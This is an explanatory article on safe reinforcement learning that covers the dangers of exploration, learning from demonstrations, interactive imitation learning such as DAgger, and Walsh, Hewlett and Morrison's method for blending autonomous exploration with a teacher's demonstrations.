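# Combining exploration with demonstrations and human teaching to make reinforcement learning safer

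## Why exploration is dangerous and what a teacher can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical score for the result of each action and gradually learns to favour actions that score well. This method has produced programs that play Go at a superhuman level, and engineers also use it to train robots, driving systems and language models. It depends on exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. A bad action in a video game only loses points, but a helicopter that tries the wrong action can crash, and later learning cannot undo the damage.

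Safe reinforcement learning deals with this problem, and one of its tools is a teacher, a person or another program that shows or tells the agent what to do, corrects it or stops it. As early as 1959, John McCarthy proposed a program that takes advice. A teacher can help the agent avoid dangerous actions, but teaching takes human time and may limit the agent to the teacher's level of skill.

### A robot near a staircase

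Suppose a robot must reach a charging dock on the far side of an open staircase. The *state* is the robot's situation, here its position on the floor. An *action* is a move in one of four directions. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, which the designer has set to 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for anything else. A *policy* gives the probability that the robot takes each action in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) describe this setup using the standard model, a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

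A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the robot can expect from there. Suppose two routes lead to the dock, a two-move route along the top of the stairs and a four-move route through a corridor. At γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the long one has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

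Suppose the floor by the stairs is slippery, so that on the short route the robot falls with probability *p* and stays at the bottom for good, earning nothing. The short route is then worth 9(1 − *p*), which is more than 7.29 for any *p* below 0.19. A robot that knew the building perfectly and maximised exactly the reward its designer specified would accept an 18 per cent chance of falling to save two moves. The designer could score a fall at −100 instead, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

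### Learning a danger by meeting it

A learning agent does not know the building perfectly, so it has to explore. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) raises the question of whether an agent can learn to navigate without ever falling off a ledge.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows why the answer is no for an agent left to itself. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each state *s*: its current estimate of the return that follows. After every move it corrects the entry it has just used,

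Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The entry for "step off the edge" keeps its starting value until the robot steps off the edge. No amount of careful driving elsewhere changes it. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which carries lessons from one situation to similar ones, and this softens the conclusion a little. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, state it with the right qualification: a robot that learns without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. A fall down one staircase may protect the robot from the next staircase, but somebody still has to pay for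 the first fall.

The agent often falls more than once. A Q-learning agent usually explores by taking the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of randomly stepping into the stairwell on each visit to the edge, and a 92 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred visits. The table may by then hold an accurate value for that step, but the agent doesn't use the table when it picks a random action.

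*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) concludes that in high-risk settings an agent cannot avoid every undesirable state without some knowledge from outside its own experience. A small amount of outside knowledge may be enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and is deciding whether to buy a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs very little prior information to choose the book.

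### Optimism, pessimism and the reset

Random moves are a crude way to explore, and theorists have long preferred more systematic methods. R-max, published by Brafman and Tennenholtz in 2003, treats every unfamiliar state as if it had the highest value any state could have. If the best possible reward is 10 per move, that value is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Until the robot has tried the stairwell, the stairwell looks more than ten times as good as the dock, so the robot heads there. This optimism keeps the robot from overlooking a better route, but it also makes the robot willing to try the stairs when it could fall down them. Amodei and colleagues add that a more sophisticated explorer, one that follows a single coherent plan over many steps, could do more damage than random moves, because a consistently bad plan goes further wrong.

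Pessimism has drawbacks too. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) compared an adapted R-max with a cautious explorer in small grid worlds. The R-max agent got stuck on its third move. The cautious agent entered only places from which it could return with a chosen probability. With that probability set to 1, it stayed out of the eastern part of one map, although there was far more to learn there. It went east once the experimenters relaxed the requirement. A harsher form of pessimism replaces the Q-learning correction with a minimum. An action's score can then fall but never rise, so one bad result keeps it low however often the action goes well afterwards. According to García and Fernández, a test of this rule in a simulated cliff world found pessimism so extreme that it could do more harm than good.

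In much of the literature, the worst consequence of optimism never occurs because agents usually train in episodes. After each attempt, the simulator or the experimenter returns the agent to the start, undamaged. In the staircase example, a fall then loses the robot at most the 9 points of that attempt. But suppose nobody picks the robot up, and each docking would have led at once to another two-move errand. The first fall then loses the robot the points from all those errands, which total 9 + 0.81 × 9 + …, or about 47.

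Theoretical work often builds in the same reset by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) observe in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an environment contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. They also identify an oddity in a common standard of success, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. The broken robot at the bottom of the stairs earns nothing, but neither would the best policy from there, so by this standard the robot performs optimally.

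Reversibility is still only an approximate stand-in for safety. Ray and colleagues object that a ban on irreversible actions also rules out good ones, such as finishing a job that nobody will want undone. The narrower idea of an irreversible *mistake* covers only actions after which the agent can never again do as well as it could have done before. The mistake can also come before the harm. A robot that rolls too fast towards the stairs can no longer avoid falling when it is one square from the edge, even though it is still upright. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) calls this *delayed danger*. It is why dangerous states include both those in which serious harm occurs and those from which the agent can no longer avoid it.

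### Safe when, and by what count

A robot can fall four hundred times in training and still end up with a safe policy. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning includes safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", but they note that most methods that alter the agent's objective aim only to make the finished policy safe. That may be enough for a robot trained in simulation, but it is not enough for one trained on a real staircase.

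Evaluating only the final policy can miss most of the unsafe behaviour that occurs during training. Ray and colleagues trained simulated robots to navigate among hazards in 18 environments, with a limit on the cost of unsafe contacts per episode. One algorithm raised a penalty whenever the agent broke the limit. By the end of training, its average overshoot was about 2 per cent of that of an ordinary algorithm with no safety constraint. Averaged over the whole of training, however, its cost per step was about 27 per cent of the ordinary algorithm's, though some of that cost was within the limit, which was above zero. It also earned only a third of the ordinary algorithm's return.

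Researchers measure safety during learning by counting unsafe events or by dividing that count by the number of actions to get a rate. The two measures can rank agents differently. An agent that falls 30 times in 100,000 actions has a lower rate than one that falls 20 times in 10,000 (0.3 per thousand actions against 2), but it has fallen ten more times. Ray and colleagues favour the rate because it allows comparison between runs of different lengths, though they concede that it can hide violent swings and that a long run can average away a bad start. The rate is a sensible measure for minor damage such as scratched paint. When a single event would be catastrophic, the count matters more, and so does the probability of finishing the run without any such event. An agent that is safe at each step with probability 0.999 has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand independent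 steps safely.

### What a teacher can supply

Terms for teaching signals vary considerably between papers. Najar and Chetouani distinguish *demonstrations*, which require the teacher to carry out the task, from other kinds of advice. They divide the other kinds into *guidance*, which concerns what the agent should do next, and *feedback*, which judges what it has already done. Two further terms describe who takes the initiative while the agent is acting. The agent makes a *query* when it asks for the teacher's action in the current situation, and the teacher makes an *intervention* by blocking or replacing the agent's action without being asked.

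These signals protect the robot at different moments. A demonstration, in which somebody steers the robot along the corridor to the dock, can come before the robot moves on its own, but it shows only a safe path and doesn't teach the robot that the stairwell is dangerous. Guidance ("turn left here") can prevent a fall if the robot follows it. Feedback on a fall comes too late to prevent that fall, although disapproval of the previous step might have helped. A query works only if the robot can recognise when it needs to ask, and an intervention works only if somebody is watching and reacts fast enough.

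Demonstrations can also be used in several ways. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the teacher's action in each recorded state and needs no reward. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) describes it as efficient and stable but fragile once the robot drifts from the states in the data, especially in tasks with physical contact, where a small position error causes a large force error. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the teacher's choices. It generalises better to new situations, but it assumes that the teacher acted optimally, which is not true of someone who is tired and slow to react.

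*Apprenticeship learning* is a looser term, and some authors use it to mean inferring rewards. Here it means learning a task with the help of demonstrations when the agent may also receive its own rewards, so it may surpass the teacher. An imitator would always take the corridor because the teacher did, while an apprentice could use the same recordings to learn what its motors do on that floor and then plan a quicker route that keeps clear of the edge.

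### The classification of García and Fernández

García and Fernández's survey, which most later authors cite on this topic, divides safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. The second group includes methods guided by a measure of risk, which the agent has to learn first, and methods that use outside knowledge. This knowledge can be initial knowledge from which ordinary learning proceeds, demonstrations from which the agent derives a policy, or advice from a teacher during learning. The survey then divides teacher advice by whether the teacher or the agent starts the exchange. In a few remaining methods, the two share control, for example by executing a weighted average of their actions.

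| Group | Advantages listed | Drawbacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | Leads the agent through the relevant states from the earliest steps | May bias the agent towards a poor policy; later exploration can still reach catastrophic states; hard to build into complex representations |
| Policy derived from demonstrations | The agent learns offline, and hence safely | The quality of the demonstrations limits performance; no answer for states that nobody demonstrated |
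| Advice at the agent's request | Keeps the agent away from catastrophic states from the start; the agent detects risk automatically, by means that carry over to other tasks | Detects short-term risk but not long-term risk |
| Advice at the teacher's initiative | Keeps the agent away from catastrophic states from the start | Timing depends on the teacher's own feelings; constant monitoring may be impractical |

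Learning from demonstrations can still be dangerous, even though it happens offline. The last step of the procedure the survey describes is to run the new policy on the real system, and a helicopter could crash during that run.

The two older bodies of work most relevant to combining exploration with teaching both fall under advice given at the teacher's initiative. In Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), the teacher gives a demonstration whenever the agent's return for an episode is too low. In Thomaz and Breazeal (2006 and 2008), human teachers send rewards and guidance when they see fit. Methods are grouped by who initiates the advice, not by the kind of signal, so the method of Walsh and colleagues falls outside the demonstration group even though it uses demonstrations. Being in this group does not mean a method is safe. García and Fernández say that researchers did not originally design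 some of these methods for safety, and they list R-max as the exploration strategy of Walsh and colleagues while noting elsewhere that R-max by itself may be unsafe.

They doubt that people in general can time their interventions consistently. The same person may intervene at one moment but not at another that looks almost identical, or may change their mind about what is risky halfway through training. They would prefer an automatic risk detector.

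### Where newer surveys place these methods

The field's main focus has since moved towards explicit constraints. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2015 scheme and then concentrates on the constrained Markov decision process, which it calls the prevalent formalism of recent years. This formalism measures harm separately from reward, as a cost *c*. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit *d*. If a fall costs 1 and *d* is 0.01, the robot may take the short route only if it would fall on at most about one trip in a hundred, whereas with the reward alone it could have taken that route even if it fell on nearly one trip in five. Because the limit applies to an average, it still permits some falls. The survey also describes a stricter version that must hold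 at every step, which engineers often enforce with a separate filter on the agent's actions.

A constraint specifies which outcomes are unacceptable but not which moves lead to them, so the first-fall problem remains and the agent still needs a teacher. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* treats demonstration and feedback as one of three routes by which human information enters the learning process, and safe reinforcement learning as a layer that can cover any of them. The survey warns against assuming that two protections are twice as good as one, because people change their behaviour as a robot changes, which can invalidate the demonstrations and the safety filter at the same time.

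Recent work on particular systems has found two of the drawbacks that García and Fernández listed. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that demonstrations before training speed up learning but leave the agent open to unsafe exploration afterwards, which has led researchers towards interventions and queries. In robotics, *BEE* (2026) sorts current methods by when the human takes over and how the agent reuses the resulting data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) finds that such systems generally still rely on the operator to monitor the robot, choose when to step in and produce the correction. It proposes giving those jobs to a second learning program and keeping the human as a backup.

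## Proofs that demonstrations can replace deliberate exploration

In 2002 Kearns and Singh published E3, an algorithm that learns to act almost as well as possible in any environment with finitely many states. The number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. E3 builds a *model*, a table of estimated probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. While its estimates for some states are unreliable, it computes policies whose only purpose is to reach those states. R-max gets much the same effect by optimistically assuming that unfamiliar states give the maximum reward.

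Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that algorithms that rely on deliberate exploration are impractical for many real machines. An autonomous helicopter would crash, and a chemical plant might explode. Their own first crash happened when a human pilot explored by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air. They proposed starting from a teacher's demonstrations instead, and proved that under certain assumptions the agent then needs no deliberate exploration.

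### The algorithm and its guarantee

The agent knows the states, the actions, the rewards and the length *H* of a run, but not the dynamics (what each action does). The designer chooses a tolerance α, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. The teacher performs the task many times. The agent records every state and action and averages the total rewards to estimate the teacher's score.
2. The agent fits a model to all the recordings so far. With finitely many states this is just counting: if "left" led to the next square in 9 tries out of 10, the model gives that result a probability of 0.9.
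3. It computes a policy that is nearly the best possible in the model.
4. It runs this policy *k* times on the real system, records what happens and averages the score.
5. If the score is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new recordings to the data and returns to step 2.

Every policy the agent runs is its best current attempt at the task. Similarly, when a controller works in a simulator but fails on the real machine, control engineers often correct the simulator by hand.

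The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's expected total reward is at least the teacher's minus α. The number of rounds is at most polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, *H*, the largest reward per step, and the numbers of states and actions. The numbers of demonstrations and test runs must be large enough, but these are polynomial too. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and also continuous systems of the form

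xₜ₊₁ = Aφ(xₜ) + Buₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u the control input, w random noise and φ a known set of features of the state. The agent has to estimate the matrices A and B. The features can be non-linear, so the form is less restrictive than it looks, and researchers had already used it to model a helicopter.

The proof relies on the Simulation Lemma. Suppose the model's probabilities are within ε of the true ones for some set of states and actions, and a policy strays outside that set with probability at most η. The policy's score in the model then differs from its real score by at most H²εR + ηHR, where R is the largest reward per step. A model can therefore be quite wrong about a stairwell and still accurately predict the score of a policy that stays in the corridor.

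After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate wherever the teacher usually goes, so it predicts the teacher's score correctly. Suppose the agent's new policy does much worse than the teacher in reality. The agent could have chosen the teacher's policy instead, so the model must have predicted that the new policy would score about as well or better. The model therefore overestimated the new policy's score, and by the lemma this can happen only if the policy often visits places where the model is wrong. Those visits supply data about those places. The agent can learn from only a limited number of these failures before the model has no serious errors left.

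### What the theorem does for safety

The algorithm removes deliberate exploration, but the agent can still be damaged while following the policy its model rates best. Suppose the teacher demonstrates only the corridor route from the staircase example. The model has no data about the slippery floor by the stairs, so the designer has to choose a default. If the default is ordinary dry floor, the short route looks best, and the robot takes it and may fall. The proof still holds with this default, since a fall is one of the failures that correct the model. Step 4 also runs each policy *k* times before the agent revises anything. The proof assumes that every run begins afresh from a start state, which isn't possible if the robot breaks.

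The limit on the number of failures is also very loose. Even for a tiny problem with 10 states, 4 actions, runs of 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, Abbeel and Ng's explicit formula gives a limit of about 16 trillion failed rounds, after about 35 trillion demonstrations. These are worst-case figures, far higher than anyone should expect to need in practice. The theorem shows that failures don't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but it tells very little to someone who can tolerate only three crashes.

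Abbeel and Ng's case for safety is therefore partly based on experience. They say that policies that try to do the task well tend to be more benign than policies that explore, and that none of the many dozens they had tried on their helicopter deliberately jerked it about as the pilot had. This is useful evidence about one helicopter, but they did not prove the general claim.

A post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, also questions the design, because the agent computes an approximate policy from an approximate model. Learning theorists generally try to avoid basing one approximation on another.

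The algorithm also stops once it roughly matches the teacher. Surpassing the teacher may require exploration again. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that adds one bonus for uncertain states and actions and another for states that deviate from the demonstrations. It outperformed its teachers on Atari games and simulated robot tasks with fewer demonstrations than earlier methods needed. However, its guarantee concerns lost reward rather than safety, and the second bonus would reward the robot for leaving the corridor.

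### Why copying the teacher is not enough

Behaviour cloning needs neither a model nor trial runs, so it seems simpler and safer. But its copy of the teacher is unreliable outside the recorded states, so one small error can lead to more. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem, called *compounding error*. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states the teacher visits. Over T steps, the copy's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε.

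For example, suppose a robot leaves the demonstrated path with probability 0.001 at each step and never finds its way back. It incurs a loss of 1 on the step where it errs and on every later step. Its expected loss is the sum of 1 − 0.999ᵗ over all steps t, which is about 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for 200 steps, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the robot could recover immediately, so that each error added only 1, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

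More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human driver, on a track floating in space. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track per lap, because the driver's laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake.

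Their answer was DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). In the first round, the teacher performs the task and the agent learns to copy the recordings. In the next round, the agent performs the task, and the teacher, without taking over, labels each state the agent reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. The agent adds these labels to the data, retrains on all of it and performs the task again.

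The imperfect agent has to act because its own mistakes determine which states it needs help with, and nobody can list those states in advance when the dynamics are unknown. In the kart game, DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each and never fell after 15. SMILe, an earlier method that switches at random among several learned policies, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. But the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, and the early laps would have wrecked a kart on a real track.

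DAgger's guarantee has the same limitation. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger lowers the bound on the extra cost from T²ε to roughly uTε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on the states the agent visits. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the improvement is large. At the top of an open staircase, one wrong step may add the maximum cost at every remaining step, so *u* is close to T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

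The designer can reduce the agent's share of control by letting the teacher choose some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks each round. In a test on a Super Mario game, Ross and colleagues got slightly better results by halving that probability each round than by giving the agent full control after the first round (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, out of roughly 4,300). Learning was much slower when the probability fell by only a tenth each round. Later variants of DAgger instead let the agent ask for help when it needs it.

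### When the agent needs to practise

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened the argument from the quadratic bound, which for over a decade had been a standard reason for letting the agent act during training. They trained the copy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the teacher's action a low probability, and bounded the chance that the copy departs from the teacher at any point in a run. If the teacher is deterministic and is among the policies the agent can represent, that chance falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. If the agent also uses the same policy at every step, the chance doesn't grow with the length of the task, so the reward lost relative to the teacher grows at most linearly with that length. Foster and colleagues also proved that interactive methods cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions.

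When one wrong step could be fatal, a natural measure is the chance that the agent departs from the demonstrator's behaviour at any step. With a million candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, the inequalities put this chance below 1 per cent after about 13,500 demonstrations. That is a lot of teaching, but the agent doesn't have to make a fatal mistake during it.

The result depends on being able to copy an action exactly, which is possible for "left" or "right" but not for a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two possible systems that cannot be distinguished from the recordings. Each has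 its own teacher, whose corrections would destabilise the other system, so a policy that imitates the teacher well will fail in one of them. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in their simulations, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states can also remove the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error in every case.

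An agent also needs practice, for a different reason, when its teacher sometimes slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), Sriraman, Liu and colleagues suppose that at each step the teacher acts at random with some probability, and ask how the agent can do as well as the teacher would without the slips. At a slip rate of 10 per cent, only about one recording of 100 steps in 38,000 contains no slip. The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the agent acts and the teacher labels the states it reaches, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the length, because the agent can follow the intended path without adding slips of its own. This version of the result assumes the agent knows how often and in what way the teacher slips, which is optimistic for a human teacher.

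Practice can also help an agent that is too simple to reproduce everything the teacher does. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved that such an agent can match the teacher's score if it can represent the teacher's value function and query the teacher in the states it reaches. No method that uses only recordings can do this in general. But practice cannot completely replace demonstrations. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), halving the permitted error quadruples the minimum number of demonstrations, even if the agent may practise.

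*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) contains the most relevant of these results for a robot near a staircase. Li and Zhang construct an environment with a cliff. The teacher mostly walks along the edge, where any wrong action means a permanent fall, and sometimes moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, which the teacher never visits and the agent can leave only if it knows how.

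In Li and Zhang's example, an agent that only copies demonstrations gets stuck in the rest area, while one that only queries the teacher falls off the edge before it has seen much. With demonstrations of the edge and a handful of queries, the agent can match the teacher exactly, with far less labeling effort than either method needs alone. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, an agent that began with 3,200 demonstrated actions explored the slope safely, but one that began with 200 still had to learn the edge first. This is a good argument for giving demonstrations before practice, although Li and Zhang count only the teacher's labeling effort and assign no penalty to acting in the environment, even when the agent falls.

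### Tasks that only a teacher makes feasible

Abbeel and Ng's theorem covers environments that an agent can also learn efficiently by exploring on its own. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010), in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, looked for tasks in which a teacher makes an exponential difference. Their example is a combination lock with *n* two-way switches, which has 2ⁿ settings. Each failed attempt rules out only one setting, so for *n* = 20 the agent may need 1,048,576 attempts, or about 12 days at one per second. A single demonstration shows the agent a setting that works.

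In Walsh and colleagues' protocol, the agent and the teacher take turns. The agent acts from a start state until the episode ends. If the teacher believes it has a better policy for that episode, it demonstrates the task from the same start state, and the agent sees the rewards as well as the actions. Abbeel and Ng's teacher gives all its demonstrations at the beginning, whereas this teacher gives them as the agent's failures show they are needed. Walsh and colleagues count only demonstrations that beat the agent's attempt by more than a chosen margin, so the agent can surpass a mediocre teacher without this counting as a failure. They call learning efficient if the number of these demonstrations stays polynomial with high probability.

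The theory connects this count to *mistake-bound learning*, which Littlestone introduced in 1987. A mistake-bound learner must answer every question, is told the right answer whenever it is wrong, and makes only a limited number of mistakes in total. An agent exploring alone needs a stronger learner, one that recognises when it doesn't know the answer and is otherwise right. This kind of learner fails on the lock because it may have to answer "I don't know" for nearly every setting.

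A mistake-bound learner is pessimistic about the lock. After the first demonstration, it predicts that the lock will open only if all 20 switches are exactly as the teacher set them. If a later demonstration opens the lock with switch 7 the other way, the learner concludes that switch 7 doesn't matter. Each useful demonstration after the first identifies at least one irrelevant switch, so 20 demonstrations are enough even if only one switch matters. The learner has no reason to try new settings on its own, so it relies on the teacher to show it what R-max would discover through optimism.

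Walsh and colleagues prove that the same approach works whenever an agent can learn the dynamics and rewards with a limited number of mistakes. In each episode, at least one of three things is likely to happen: the agent does nearly as well as the teacher, it runs into something its model predicts wrongly, or the teacher's demonstration contains something the model predicts wrongly. The agent corrects its model in the last two cases, so they can happen only a limited number of times.

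Pessimism makes this agent more cautious than one that is optimistic about what it doesn't know, but the proof still allows it to learn by making mistakes. The teacher responds only after the episode ends, too late to prevent any harm in it. In one version of the algorithm, when the agent's pessimistic model contains no route to the goal, the agent gets a demonstration by acting at random until the episode ends, or by ending the episode if it can. Acting at random makes this version worse, because it can be dangerous near a staircase, and a designer would want to replace it with an explicit request for help.

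The experiments involved little danger. In a simulated taxi task on a 5 × 5 grid, the agent received 4 to 7 demonstrations per trial and reached optimal behaviour sooner than the best existing method for learning alone. In a simulated world of toy blocks, it learned from one good demonstration which actions worked, and it eventually performed optimally even when the teacher used ineffective actions half the time. A Lego robot doing the taxi task needed 5 demonstrations from a person and 159 learning steps when it already knew how the walls behaved, and 10 demonstrations and 516 steps when it had to learn that too. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison built their 2011 method on this protocol.

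## The method of Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison

In the 2010 protocol of Walsh and colleagues, the agent has no incentive to explore, so the teacher has to show it easy things as well as hard ones. Suppose a robot can move in four directions from each of 100 floor squares. Under this protocol, it may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the 400 combinations of square and direction, while an optimistic explorer such as R-max could learn the whole floor without any. Demonstrations are more useful for a combination lock with 20 switches, where a single one can save a million attempts.

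Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, tried to make both savings at once. Their agent explores whatever it can learn efficiently alone. Before each attempt it reports the return it expects, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if that return is too low. They assume that avoiding a demonstration matters far more than avoiding a step taken by the agent. This assumption is reasonable in a simulator, but most of the doubts about the method's safety arise from it.

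### Learning with "don't know" answers

The exploring half of the method uses KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner receives a series of questions, such as how likely the robot is to slip if it steps left from a certain square. For each question, it outputs either a prediction or "don't know". After a "don't know", it observes an outcome, which may be noisy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "don't know" outputs must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

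To learn a slip probability, for instance, the learner can answer "don't know" until the robot has taken the step often enough, and then give the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence after 185 steps.

If a KWIK learner can learn both the dynamics and the rewards, an agent can explore efficiently by treating every "don't know" as the best possible outcome. This generalizes R-max and works for any environment small enough to write out as a table, but not for the combination lock. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) points out that the standard KWIK guarantee covers only learners that can represent the environment without error. If the model cannot describe a wet floor, for example, the learner can make confident but wrong predictions about it.

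Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), relaxed the ban on wrong predictions. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible explanations of the data. A learner that may never be wrong can need 1,048,575 "don't know" answers before it finds the right one. If it may be wrong once, about 1,448 are enough, and if it may be wrong twice, about 305. They compare this to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a drop, where having a second egg lets you skip floors instead of trying each one in turn.

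Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison extended this idea to noisy outcomes and called the result KWIK-MBP. MBP stands for mistake-bound predictor, the type of learner the 2010 protocol uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, a KWIK-MBP learner answers "don't know" at most K times and makes at most M mistakes, where K and M are polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

Sayedi and colleagues treat "don't know" as the cautious answer because they assume that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Their learner is told the correct answer afterwards, whatever it said. A robot usually finds out the correct answer only by making the move in question, so whether "don't know" is cautious depends on what the robot does next. In this method, the robot responds to "don't know" by exploring to find the answer.

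### Counting demonstrations

The 2011 method counts only the episodes in which the teacher demonstrates, whereas the 2010 theory counted the episodes in which the agent did much worse than the teacher. Let V_A be the true expected return of the agent's policy from the start state, and V_T the teacher's. A *teacher-interaction bound* is a number of demonstrations that is enough to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that between consecutive demonstrations, and after the last one, the agent takes only polynomially many steps while V_A is below V_T − ε.

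Walsh and colleagues prove that this number is never larger than the 2010 count. Any number of demonstrations that is enough to bring the agent up to the teacher's level is also enough to keep its exploration polynomial.

The method tries to make the number of demonstrations as small as possible, but it only requires the number of poor steps to be polynomial, which can still be large. The 2010 paper gives a bound for table-based learning that grows as S²A/ε², where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. For the 100-square building with ε = 0.1, this comes to 4 million "don't know" answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

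### How an episode runs

The agent knows the states, the actions, the time limit and the tolerances ε and δ. The designer chooses a number *k* of at least 2 and sets up the learners so that their model eventually predicts returns to within ε/k. Each episode has four steps.

1. The agent finds the best policy in its current model and computes U_A, the return it expects from that policy.
2. It reports U_A to the teacher.
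3. If U_A is below V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε, the teacher demonstrates the task from the same start state, and the agent learns from every step of the demonstration.
4. The agent acts until the episode ends, replanning and updating its model after each step.

When it plans, the agent treats a "don't know" about a move as if the move led to a state that gives the maximum reward forever. It treats every actual prediction as correct, though some may be wrong. These predictions are often pessimistic, as they were for the lock.

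Suppose V_T = 10, ε = 2 and k = 2. The agent is good enough if its true return is at least 8, the model should be accurate to within 1, and the teacher demonstrates whenever the forecast is below 10 − ½ × 2 = 9.

| Agent | Forecast U_A | True return V_A | Demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Accurate, a little worse than the teacher | 8.5 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Accurate, close to the teacher | 9.5 | 9.5 | No |
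| Overconfident | 40 | 2 | No |

The pessimistic agent is right about its own policy but doesn't know a better one. Under its model, the teacher's policy must be worth 4 or less, because otherwise the agent would have chosen that policy. The teacher's policy is actually worth 10, so a demonstration is likely to contradict the model somewhere.

The agent that forecasts 8.5 is already good enough, but the teacher sees only the forecast, which can be off by up to 1, so an agent that forecasts 8.5 might be worth only 7.5. A threshold of 9 ensures that every agent worth less than 8 gets a demonstration, since such an agent always forecasts less than 9 if its forecast is accurate to within 1. Raising *k* to 4 would lower the threshold to 8.5 and avoid some unnecessary demonstrations, but the model would then have to be accurate to within 0.5. Walsh and colleagues say that a larger *k* can raise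 or lower the number of demonstrations, depending on the problem.

The overconfident agent predicts that it will earn 40, but it earns 2 and gets no help. As it visits the places where it predicted reward and finds none, its forecast falls. If the forecast drops below 9, the teacher steps in at the start of the next episode.

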